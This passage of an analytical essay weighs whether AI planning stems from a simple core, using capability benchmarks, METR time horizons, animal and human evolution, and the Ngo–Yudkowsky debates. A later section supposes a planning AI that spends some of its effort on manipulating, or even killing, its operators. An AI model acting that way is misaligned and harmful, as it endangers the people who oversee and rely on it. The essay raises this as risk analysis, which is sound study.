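Reasoning models could have been a leap in planning and only a small step in general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale, offers a rough check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, scales the index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record from 20 June 2024. On 12 September, 84 days later, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview reached 136.64 and 135.77.

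The record therefore rose by 6.64 points in about 2.8 months. By AI Impacts' measure, the size of the jump depends on how fast the index was rising before:

months ahead of trend = 12 × (6.64 / earlier points per year) − 2.8.

Epoch AI's analyses offer three possible rates.

| Earlier rate | Time normally needed for 6.64 points | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (models without reasoning) | 13.3 months | 10.5 months |
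| 8 points a year (all models before April 2024) | 10.0 months | 7.2 months |
| 15 points a year (all models after April 2024) | 5.3 months | 2.6 months |

The last row probably understates the jump, because the reasoning models helped produce the rate of 15 points a year. But the other rows may overstate it. Epoch AI dates the faster progress from April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. If that is right, something else had already sped up progress. Epoch AI also warns that the early part of the index is very uncertain.

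o1-mini's score is also imprecise, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. At 8 points a year, its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore represent anywhere from 4.5 to 12 months of progress. The lead was also gone by the following February, when OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 137.6.

The step looks bigger if we include the full version of o1, which reached 142.7 in December 2024. By then the record had risen 12.7 points in six months, which would have taken about 19 months at the earlier rate of 8 points a year. All of these figures are far below the jumps of ten years' progress that AI Impacts counted in other technologies. But AI moves much faster than ship design, so a single year of progress can matter a great deal.

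The index's units have no fixed meaning. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily as large as the step from 115 to 130. A single number can also hide differences in planning ability. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 on the index, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 or 142.0, depending on the version. These scores suggest similar general ability, yet R1 solved almost eight times as many of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems. Reasoning training seems to have helped much more with planning than with the average test.

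Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more careful method. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on each of four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted the later ones. On three measures, two straight lines described the results best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Jumps in AI Impacts' survey also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress.

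But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't prove there was a jump. The fourth measure, a test of writing code for unusual machine-learning problems with few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have focused much of their training.

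Epoch AI also points out that several changes came at about the same time. Models began to write out their reasoning, and developers used more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) and gave models more computing power for each question. The trend doesn't show which of these changes mattered most. Perhaps there was no single missing part, and each change made the others much more useful.

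Since then, progress has come in smaller steps. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a typical leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. A company that had found a core its competitors lacked should have kept its lead for longer.

### Longer tasks

METR, a research group that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures something closer to everyday planning. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

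The horizon doubled about every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration to October 2024, just after o1-preview. That date fits the arrival of reasoning models better than the April date for the index does. The horizon kept growing afterwards, so reasoning models didn't gain long-range planning all at once. GPT-5, released almost a year after o1-preview, still failed half of its attempts at tasks of three and a half hours.

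METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they can no longer show whether progress in the best models is speeding up or slowing down. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. A long task also doesn't always need much planning. A programmer might spend four hours on twenty small repairs, and a model could finish them all without planning far ahead.

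### A steep rise on a steady trend

Ruthenis thought the mark of general intelligence was being able to work out tactics for a new game before playing it. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is harder in one way, because nobody explains the rules. It puts an AI system in small, unfamiliar worlds that resemble video games. The system has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve all the worlds.

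The best AI score at the release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Meanwhile, the record on Epoch AI's index rose from 158.6 in March to 167 in September, or about 17 points a year, a little above the usual rate. Someone who followed only the test scores would think that a missing ability had arrived during the summer, but the index shows no such jump.

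Both can be true because most tests respond to ability along an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI uses such a curve to combine mathematics tests. It assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and ability rises by two units at a time, starting five units below the difficulty of the question, the chance of success goes from 0.7% to 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. A test whose questions are all about equally hard will therefore show almost nothing for a while and then a great deal, even if ability rises at a constant speed. An index that combines many tests of different difficulty will hardly register it.

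The curve explains only part of what happened on ARC-AGI-3. According to the curve, rising from Opus 4.6's 0.50% to Opus 5's 30.16% takes about 4.5 units of ability, while rising from there to Astra's 62.7% takes about 1.4. But on the index, Opus 5 was 6.6 points above Opus 4.6, and Astra was 5.4 points above Opus 5. So the first rise was much steeper than the models' general abilities would suggest. Opus 5 may have gained some skill that is especially important for this test, such as exploring systematically, or Anthropic may have trained it on similar games.

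The software around a model can also be the missing part. The 62.7% score came from ARC Prize's standard setup for comparing models. On the same day, ARC Prize also tested Astra with OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, which serves as its working memory, and Astra scored 99.9%. Both tests used the same network, so if it had a planner, the planner was present in both, and better context management let the model score higher.

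### The forecast about GPT-6

In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that adding more layers to GPT-3 would not by itself produce "GPT-6 which is a true AGI". He thought that training a model to predict text did not develop deep enough ways of solving problems. GPT-6 Astra has the same number as the hypothetical model in his forecast.

Astra can't settle this, whether or not it counts as an AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking). Developers have added layers, but they have also rewarded models for solving problems, which is a fairly direct way to supply what Yudkowsky thought was missing.

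The nearest thing to a test is to compare models trained to reason with those that weren't. On Epoch AI's index, reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others gained about 6, which favours Yudkowsky a little. But the non-reasoning models weren't pure text predictors, since developers had used reinforcement learning to make them helpful. The comparison also stops early, because the last model to set a record among non-reasoning models was GPT-4.5, in February 2025.

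The same history weakens one of Ngo's points. He was reassured that GPT-3 could reason without first learning to act in complex environments. Since then, the models that plan best have needed a good deal of training on tasks, but this training built on some existing ability. Llama 3.1 could already solve more than half of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, and its main weakness was in solving the same problems under unfamiliar names.

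## What human evolution shows

People can plan for conditions that none of their ancestors encountered, as they did when they sent rovers to Mars. Chimpanzees are much worse at this and have never learned to make fire, although their ancestors separated from ours only about six or seven million years ago and their brains share the same basic design as ours. Many people who expect a simple core infer that a small change in the brain must have brought an enormous gain, and that a small change in an AI system could do the same.

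### From handaxes to nuclear power

Natural selection did not favour early humans for being able to design nuclear power plants. In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that it had favoured chipping flint handaxes and scheming against rivals, and that the genes behind those skills also turned out to enable people to build power plants.

He sketched how this might have happened. Early gains in intelligence may have come from something like sexual selection for neatly chipped handaxes. At some point, outwitting other people began to matter much more for having children, so natural selection favoured brains that were good at modelling other people. People could then use the same ability to think about their own thinking, which made their intelligence much more general. All this happened on the same savanna, and evolutionary success still meant leaving descendants.

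Yudkowsky contrasted this with beavers, which build dams using abilities specialised for the job. Iron claws would help many animals, but none has evolved a tendency to look for ore, make charcoal and smelt iron. Cats have pieces of consequentialist reasoning, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, they don't imagine plans that cross between fields.

His sketch is a guess about prehistory. It describes a series of changes that built on one another, including a threshold at which scheming became advantageous, but no short procedure that arrived all at once.

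Chimpanzees also seem to have some of the procedure. *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* describes a 1970 experiment with two series of five locked, transparent boxes. Each box held the key to the next. One series ended in a box with food, and the other series ended in an empty box. The chimpanzees had to choose between the keys to the two first boxes, and they learned to choose the one that led to food. Yudkowsky concluded that backward chaining isn't unique to humans. He knew of no non-primate that could do this, but a commenter thought that crows, octopuses, and whales and their relatives could.

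If the core is just the loop of predicting, scoring and choosing, the chimpanzees' success is a problem for the argument, because they would have had the core for millions of years without building anything more complicated than a simple tool. Someone who believes in a core could answer that it is something chimpanzees lack, such as the ability to plan with newly invented concepts, which Ruthenis emphasises. But then the gap between humans and chimpanzees can't also be evidence for what the core is.

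### Do apes and ravens plan?

Researchers disagree about how much planning other animals do. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested five bonobos and five orangutans that had learned to use a tool to get food out of a device. The apes could pick up suitable or unsuitable tools while the device was blocked, and then had to leave the room. They often took a suitable tool with them and brought it back an hour later, and a few did so after a whole night.

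Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar behaviour in five ravens in 2017. The birds had learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it. When the researchers took the box away and later offered a tray of objects, the ravens usually chose the stone. They also saved tokens that they could exchange for food. Some delays lasted 17 hours.

Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues objected that the ravens' training had repeatedly paired the stone with food, so the birds might have chosen it because they had come to value it, without thinking about the future. Johan Lind, a biologist at Stockholm University, tested this idea in a computer simulation. His simulated animal never predicted anything. It learned to value whatever tended to come before food, then whatever tended to come before that, and did about as well as the ravens. According to *The close link between artificial intelligence and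 associative learning in pigeons* (2025), Lind finds it paradoxical that biologists dismiss this kind of learning as too simple to explain complex animal behaviour when it has produced humanlike behaviour in computers.

Epstein (1987), in *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires*, describes a pigeon that pushed a box towards a banana hanging out of reach, stopped underneath, climbed up and pecked. The bird already knew how to push boxes, and the sight of a box under a banana already prompted it to climb and peck. Pushing the box happened to create that sight, which set off the next habit and made the sequence look planned.

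Other experiments have failed to find planning. In 2008 Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck found that chimpanzees did not save tokens for a later exchange, although they succeeded in a task with tools. Earlier studies had suggested that jays store food where they expect to go hungry, but when Piero Amodio and colleagues tested jays again in 2021, the birds spread their food evenly. Povinelli and Henley (2020) reject assumptions behind research on whether chimpanzees understand cause and effect when they use tools.

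These studies used few animals, and an animal that fails one test may still plan in other situations. Still, the studies make it harder to say what humans gained. If apes and ravens really plan, the basic procedure is old and widespread. If they rely on learned associations, then simple learning can produce behaviour that experts mistake for planning, which supports the view that a large stock of heuristics could be enough for a capable system.

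### A larger brain of the usual kind

The human brain shows no obvious sign of a new component. In 2009 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimated that four men's brains had an average of 86 billion neurons. Extending the pattern from other primates gives about 93 billion for a brain of this size, so the human brain has roughly the expected number. Herculano-Houzel describes it as a scaled-up primate brain. By the same pattern, a chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons.

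The number of neurons therefore roughly tripled, which is not obviously a small change. This suggests that humans could have gained a great deal from having more neurons of the same kind, much as language models have gained from being larger. But more neurons aren't sufficient. An African elephant has about 257 billion, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for its role in controlling movement. Cell counts also can't rule out a new procedure, since a small change in how neurons connect could matter a great deal without affecting their number.

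Behavioural tests give more evidence about which abilities changed. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave young children, chimpanzees and orangutans the same tests. The physical tasks included finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a tool. The social tasks included learning from a demonstration, communicating and working out what someone was trying to do.

| Group | Number tested | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
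|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 105 | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | 59% | 33% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at the physical tasks, and were worse at using a stick to reach a reward. Their early advantage was in learning from others, and the largest gap was in learning from a demonstration, where most of the children succeeded and most of the apes failed. This is some evidence that humans are not born with a much better general planner, because one might expect such a planner to help with physical problems too.

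The comparison has limits. Humans ran the tests for every species, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children. A planner might also develop after the age of two and a half. Adults would do far better, but they would have spent years using their social abilities to learn from other people, so their scores would reflect culture as well as the brain.

### How culture could produce a threshold

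The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success mainly to such learning. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solid parts for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but the remaining poison can damage health over many years. A cook who kept only the steps with visible benefits would slowly poison her family, so she does better to copy her elders, even if none of them can explain the recipe.

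Hanson also thinks culture explains most of the gap between humans and other apes, which fits his view that ability is mainly a stock of knowledge. In the 2021 conversations, Ngo pointed out that people raised without culture are very bad at pursuing goals. Yudkowsky replied that human genes assume a normal upbringing, so a person who grows up without one is like a broken machine. His reply explains why isolated people do so badly, but it also implies that the genes don't produce a good planner by themselves.

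Culture can create a sharp threshold without any change in how people plan. Suppose each generation of a group invents 5 new skills for every 100 it already has, but forgets some of the old ones. If it forgets 6%, its stock of skills shrinks by 1% a generation and eventually almost disappears. If it forgets only 4%, the stock grows by 1% a generation and, after a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years, is roughly 20,000 times as large. A slight improvement in memory, language or teaching would be enough to move a group from decline to growth.

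But people at the time would hardly notice the growth, because the stock would take about 70 generations to double. So a change can look sudden compared with six million years of evolution and still look gradual to those living through it.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because somebody has to invent the skills. One commenter found it suspicious that general reasoning and the ability to sustain culture seemed to appear in humans at about the same time. The commenter also thought that the outsized contributions of individual scientists and inventors counted in favour of reasoning. Modern engineering relies on planning as well as tradition. Reasoning and culture could easily have developed together, since a good idea is more valuable when others can copy it, and a person who has learned more can have better ideas.

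### Evolution was not trying to build engineers

Even if something in the brain changed suddenly, AI might not follow the same path. Christiano, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, replies that chimpanzee evolution "is not primarily selecting for making and using technology". A chimpanzee has to find food, avoid danger and compete with other chimpanzees, and being slightly better at science would barely increase its number of offspring. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage, so they should find weak versions of useful abilities long before strong ones.

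Yudkowsky restated this argument with an analogy to aircraft. Evolution wasn't selecting for fast flight, so it happened to produce something that a few alterations could turn into a jet engine. An industry that earned money from speed would have built propeller planes first. He accepted a weak version of the point and called GPT-3 a paper aeroplane that biology could never have produced. But he doubted that AI's equivalent of propeller planes would transform the economy before its equivalent of jets arrived.

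Ngo wrote *Continuing the takeoffs debate* to examine Christiano's reply. He gave only about 50% to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along, and 30% to the claim that AI developers will avoid similar oversights. He considered three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture:

- Culture may bring little benefit until an animal's other abilities are already good (40%).
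- It may have been useful earlier, but evolution missed it because culture needs several individuals to cooperate (45%).
- The necessary abilities may be complicated and depend on others that take a long time to evolve (15%).

The percentages are his rough estimates of how likely each reason is to be the most important. Only the second clearly supports Christiano. For the first, Ngo cited work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through an average of 10 people before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% the average is 20, and at 99% it is 100. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore matter far more when accuracy is already high than when it is low, whatever evolution is selecting for.

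Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra. Her ability in algebra jumps because physics has already taught her a lot of mathematics, but it would be odd to say that she had overlooked algebra, since she had been trying to learn physics. Shah thought that AI developers would be like someone who had studied algebra from the start, because they select directly for intelligence.

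Ngo proposed a thought experiment to separate the two views, in which people breed monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to improve much more gradually than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards another abrupt rise.

AI developers come closer to this than natural selection did, but Ngo argued that they might still miss things because they don't design most of what happens inside a neural network and can't always measure the abilities they want. If they train for whatever is easiest to score and hope that it generalises, they could resemble evolution more than Christiano supposes. Scientists also sometimes neglect a good idea for years, as many AI researchers neglected neural networks, and much more computing power may be available by the time someone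 returns to it.

### What each generation loses

Parents can't pass on their knowledge of tools or the local landscape through their genes, so each child has to learn it again. Ngo called this limit the genomic bottleneck and argued that it made people general learners who are good at unfamiliar tasks. A neural network can store what it learns directly in its parameters, so training might produce a system that knows a great deal but is less general. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck had made humans more general.

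A commenter who disagreed pointed out that most human DNA has no known function, so there seems to be plenty of room for more information. Another replied that useful DNA is hard to maintain because natural selection has to keep removing harmful mutations, while DNA that does nothing needs no maintenance. The first commenter also argued that training large networks tends to compress information, since there are more ways to arrange a network around a compact solution than around one that uses nearly every parameter. If that is right, AI could be pushed towards generality even without a genome.

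In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) uses the same loss of knowledge to reject the whole comparison. Animals take many billions of learning steps during their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die, and their genes change only slightly from one generation to the next. Human culture began to save some of what people learned, so later generations could build on it. Pope thinks this fixed an enormous inefficiency that could be fixed only once. AI training has no comparable waste, because each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced.

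He argues that AI could jump for the same reason only if developers built a learning process inside the system, gave it billions of times more power to improve than ordinary training has, and let it run without supervision. He also rejected attempts to defend evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI in a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*.

Pope's essay won the $50,000 first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that the essay is misleading about evolutionary history. Other animals also learn from one another, and one reader had the impression that chimpanzees that grow up without this knowledge die in the wild. If so, culture did not begin suddenly with humans, and something else must explain why human culture kept growing.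 Another reader noted that human abilities rose sharply again after the invention of farming, without a recent change in human brains. Pope's explanation accounts for the start of culture better than for later accelerations like this one.

Readers also suggested ways AI could still get a boost. An AI that understood causes well enough to build on its own insights could draw on all the knowledge humanity has already written down, whereas early humans started with almost nothing. One reader thought training models to reason in long chains of thought had made evolution a better comparison, because the model now does some of its own problem-solving within the larger training process. That seems right, but developers reward and monitor this reasoning, and the first reasoning models brought a gain on broad tests equal to months of earlier progress, which is far smaller than the gap between chimpanzees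 and people.

### How sharp can the edge be?

Tallinn pictured general intelligence as a pit, where a system that goes over the edge keeps improving itself. Humans seem to have stopped right at the edge. Our species has existed for at least ten thousand generations, and for most of that time people slowly accumulated knowledge without becoming vastly more intelligent. Tallinn argued that this limits how sharp the edge can be. If it were extremely sharp, evolution should have carried humans over it instead of leaving them there for a hundred thousand years.

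Yudkowsky offered several explanations for the long delay. Greater intelligence might have stopped leading to more children before humans got far enough. People who invent something like science capture only a small part of its benefits, so natural selection does little to favour them. Humanity might also be going over the edge now, by building AI. He still accepted that the delay was at least a hint that the edge might not be so sharp.

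Tallinn's argument works best against the idea that anything slightly above the ape level must improve explosively. It is weaker for software because people, unlike an AI, cannot copy their minds, inspect their neurons or test an altered version of themselves in an afternoon. An AI might therefore improve explosively at a level of ability where a human would not.

Tallinn also noted that AI took decades to pass through the range of human ability in board games, although the differences between people are supposedly tiny compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo's loss of one game to Lee Sedol the best argument for a relatively slow rise in AI ability. If small improvements always made a program vastly stronger, it would be surprising to find one close enough to a human champion to lose a game to him.

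### A short change need not be a short planner

The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees gives a rough upper limit on how much evolution had to change. An international consortium compared the two genomes in 2005 and found about 35 million single-letter differences and about five million places where one species has gained or lost a stretch of DNA. An efficient list of the single-letter differences would take about 40 megabytes. Most of these differences probably have nothing to do with intelligence, so the relevant part of the list could be much shorter, but it could still consist of thousands of small adjustments.

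This supports a weak form of compactness, since a fairly short set of instructions can turn a brain like a chimpanzee's into one like ours. But those instructions need not contain a planner. A gene that lets brain cells keep dividing for a little longer could add billions of neurons, and years of learning could then fill them with thousands of separate skills. The genetic change would be short even if human planning were a collection of ad hoc tricks.

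Human evolution provides better evidence for a threshold than for a simple core. Human knowledge kept growing while that of other apes did not, and either better copying or better reasoning could have caused this. A simple core would explain the difference, but so would a larger brain together with slightly better teaching.

These explanations are hard to separate because this has happened only once. Only a species that had crossed the threshold could ask about it, so we would find such a jump in our own past even if such jumps were extremely rare. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a simple core exists, and that a history like ours would be 90% likely with a core and 60% likely without one. Learning about human evolution should then raise their confidence in the core to 60%. It would raise their confidence much further only if brain size and culture could hardly explain that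 history, but the children's test scores suggest that culture explains a good deal of it.

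## Can planning be separated from other abilities?

People have language, mathematics and long-range planning together, so we can't tell from human evolution whether a mind could have some of these abilities without the others. AI developers can try to build such a mind. If planning is one ability among many, they could in principle make a system that surpasses people at science but doesn't choose actions for their effects on the world. If general capability brings planning with it, they can avoid building a planner only by stopping short of high capability.

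Planning depends on some other abilities. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can reach many long-range goals must contain an accurate world model. But a system might have that knowledge without being able to plan. Taylor allowed for this possibility in 2017, expecting superintelligent general systems to be good at consequentialist reasoning but saying that narrow systems, which work in a single field, might not have the ability in full generality.

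AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a narrow system of this kind. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence could solve this problem, which some people doubted. In 2021 he said he could not have predicted that a program with less general intelligence than a person would solve it first. So excellent prediction in a difficult field doesn't require broad planning. AlphaFold 2 is weaker evidence about jobs with many different steps.

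### Services instead of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks limited systems could do those jobs too. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. Together, these services could do whatever people want from AI, including developing new services, without any single system pursuing its own goals in the wider world. For example, a drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict side effects and another to design trials, while its managers decide which drug to develop.

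A simple core could exist in Drexler's world. The service that designs trials might search through possible trials and predict their results, much as the route planner does with streets. Drexler disputes that high capability requires one agent that plans across every field.

Somebody still has to fit the services together. Taylor thought that leaving this to people might take a great deal of their labour, and that they might plan less well than an advanced AI would. People would also be slower. Suppose a project has 100 steps, a service needs one minute for each, and a manager needs an hour to choose the next step. The project takes about 102 hours. If a planning system can choose the next step in a minute, the project takes a little over three hours. A company with competitors would have a strong reason to replace the manager, at least where mistakes do little harm.

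In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives three reasons why AI systems might come to plan as agents. People may build planners because planners are useful. The most efficient training methods may produce planners even for jobs that don't need them. Planning may also arise in any sufficiently sophisticated system, whatever its developers wanted.

Only the by-product argument implies that planning is inseparable from capability. Planning's usefulness depends on what customers want, and the available techniques depend on what researchers have discovered, so both could change. These two factors also make it harder to tell from existing models whether planning can be separated from other abilities. If every leading model can plan, this may be only because every leading company trained its models to do so.

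### A mathematician with no wider goals

Ngo suggested a theorem-prover as a system that might be highly capable without being much of an agent. One AI would set problems and another would learn to solve them. He thought the solver could become far better than any person at proving theorems and still have no goals about the real world.

Yudkowsky pointed out that human mathematicians pursue goals, since they prove smaller results to prove larger ones. But he could imagine an AI mathematician in which a network like GPT-3 recognises promising steps and a search procedure like AlphaZero's supplies the direction. Such a system might be very powerful without reasoning about itself. He would have switched to this approach immediately if he had known of a theorem whose proof would protect the world from dangerous AI.

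Even this mathematician would choose actions for their consequences. Its actions would be steps in a proof and its outcomes would be formulas, as they were for the General Problem Solver in the 1950s. But it would lack a model of the world outside mathematics. So Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that developers might be able to confine planning to one field, which is different from building a capable system that doesn't plan at all.

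Yudkowsky expected confinement to be harder in science. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, and planning an experiment means searching for a setup whose result would distinguish between them. People also have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. He thought skill at theorem-proving would spread to other fields more slowly than most skills. He said an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were about as intelligent as an ordinary person, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

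### OpenAI's mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from one AI agent that received one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

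Some of this work resembles the proofs Yudkowsky had in mind, which a machine can check and nobody has to understand. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the proof is correct but have learned very little from its 166 dense pages.

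Many of the October results remain unverified. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated a central argument, and it revised another fourteen, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, considered only seven relevant, and found one with a formally verified proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

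Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an independent advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them. OpenAI hasn't published its prompts. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work.

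Even if every proof is correct, the results can't settle whether mathematical ability can be separated from wider planning, because OpenAI hasn't said what else the model can do. The company calls it a frontier model, which suggests that it is a general-purpose system. GPT-6 Astra is certainly general-purpose, and *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra also made progress on open problems.

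OpenAI's earlier mathematical success also came from a general model. In 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* contrasts this model with AlphaProof, a more specialised DeepMind system. An OpenAI researcher said the same reinforcement-learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for nearly ten hours.

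So a method that helped produce a model that is strong at mathematics also helped produce agents. That fits Yudkowsky's view that different skills share patterns, as driving a red car and driving a blue one do. But a company also saves effort by developing one method for all its products, so we could see the same result even if the skills had little in common. To test Ngo's idea, developers would have to train a model on mathematics alone until it reached this level, then measure how much extra training it needed to plan in other fields.

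### A planner for imaginary situations

Ngo's planner for imaginary situations only describes plans, even if someone gives it the real world as its input. Soares expected listeners to object that describing plans is still different from carrying them out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that such a planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from something much more dangerous. In the five-line route planner, for example, someone could replace `output best` with `drive(best)`.

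He also doubted that ordinary training would produce an AI that cares only about imaginary outcomes. Natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, but it didn't produce animals that explicitly try to leave as many as possible. Training on imaginary problems might similarly fail to produce a planner with no interest in the real world. An AI's plans could also do harm even if the AI never acts. If it designs a dangerous protein, the danger is much the same whether the software sends the design straight to a laboratory or a person reads it and emails it.

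Ngo then suggested training the AI to give only short descriptions of its plans. He hoped it might spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on how to manipulate the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to design molecular machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. To be safe, the AI would have to spend so little time on this that it never finished the thought. He also didn't think short plans were safer. A computer can safely print "go save the world", but that plan is useless. He thought the danger depends on how much work it takes to find the plan.

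But an AI can work hard on a problem without thinking about its operators. Ngo proposed estimating how likely an AI engineer is to start modelling people by comparing how much extra reward it would get from doing so with how much it would get from becoming better at engineering. Modelling people may bring no extra reward if a simulator scores the AI's designs, but a good deal if people score them by how convincing they look. Whether a planner thinks about its operators could therefore depend on how developers train it as well as on how capable it is.

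### What test scores have in common

If different abilities share a mechanism, models that do well on one test should do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. Correlations were about as high between different kinds of test as between similar ones.

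Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for the patterns behind such correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation. The analysis included tests created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with estimates.

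One component accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it is a general factor, and models that score high on it tend to do well on everything. The next component was barely larger than random data would produce, but its largest weights formed a pattern.

| Test | What it involves | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks | 0.42 |
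| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

A model that scores high on this component is better at acting as an agent, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than you would expect from its general ability. The top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". GPT-5 was among the bottom five.

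Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Test scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

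Unrelated abilities can easily look connected if both improve over time. Suppose planning and mathematics have nothing in common, but separate teams improve each by 10 points a year. Each model's two scores also vary randomly and independently around these trends, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The scores then have a correlation of 0.89 among models released evenly over five years, but only 0.25 among models released within a single year. Both correlations are entirely due to the two abilities improving over the same period. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, since models released many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

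Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the general factor over time. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared, it accounted for 64%. A second factor seemed to distinguish tests that depend on long chains of reasoning from those that depend on broad recall. If so, reasoning training has partly separated the two kinds of ability. But Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

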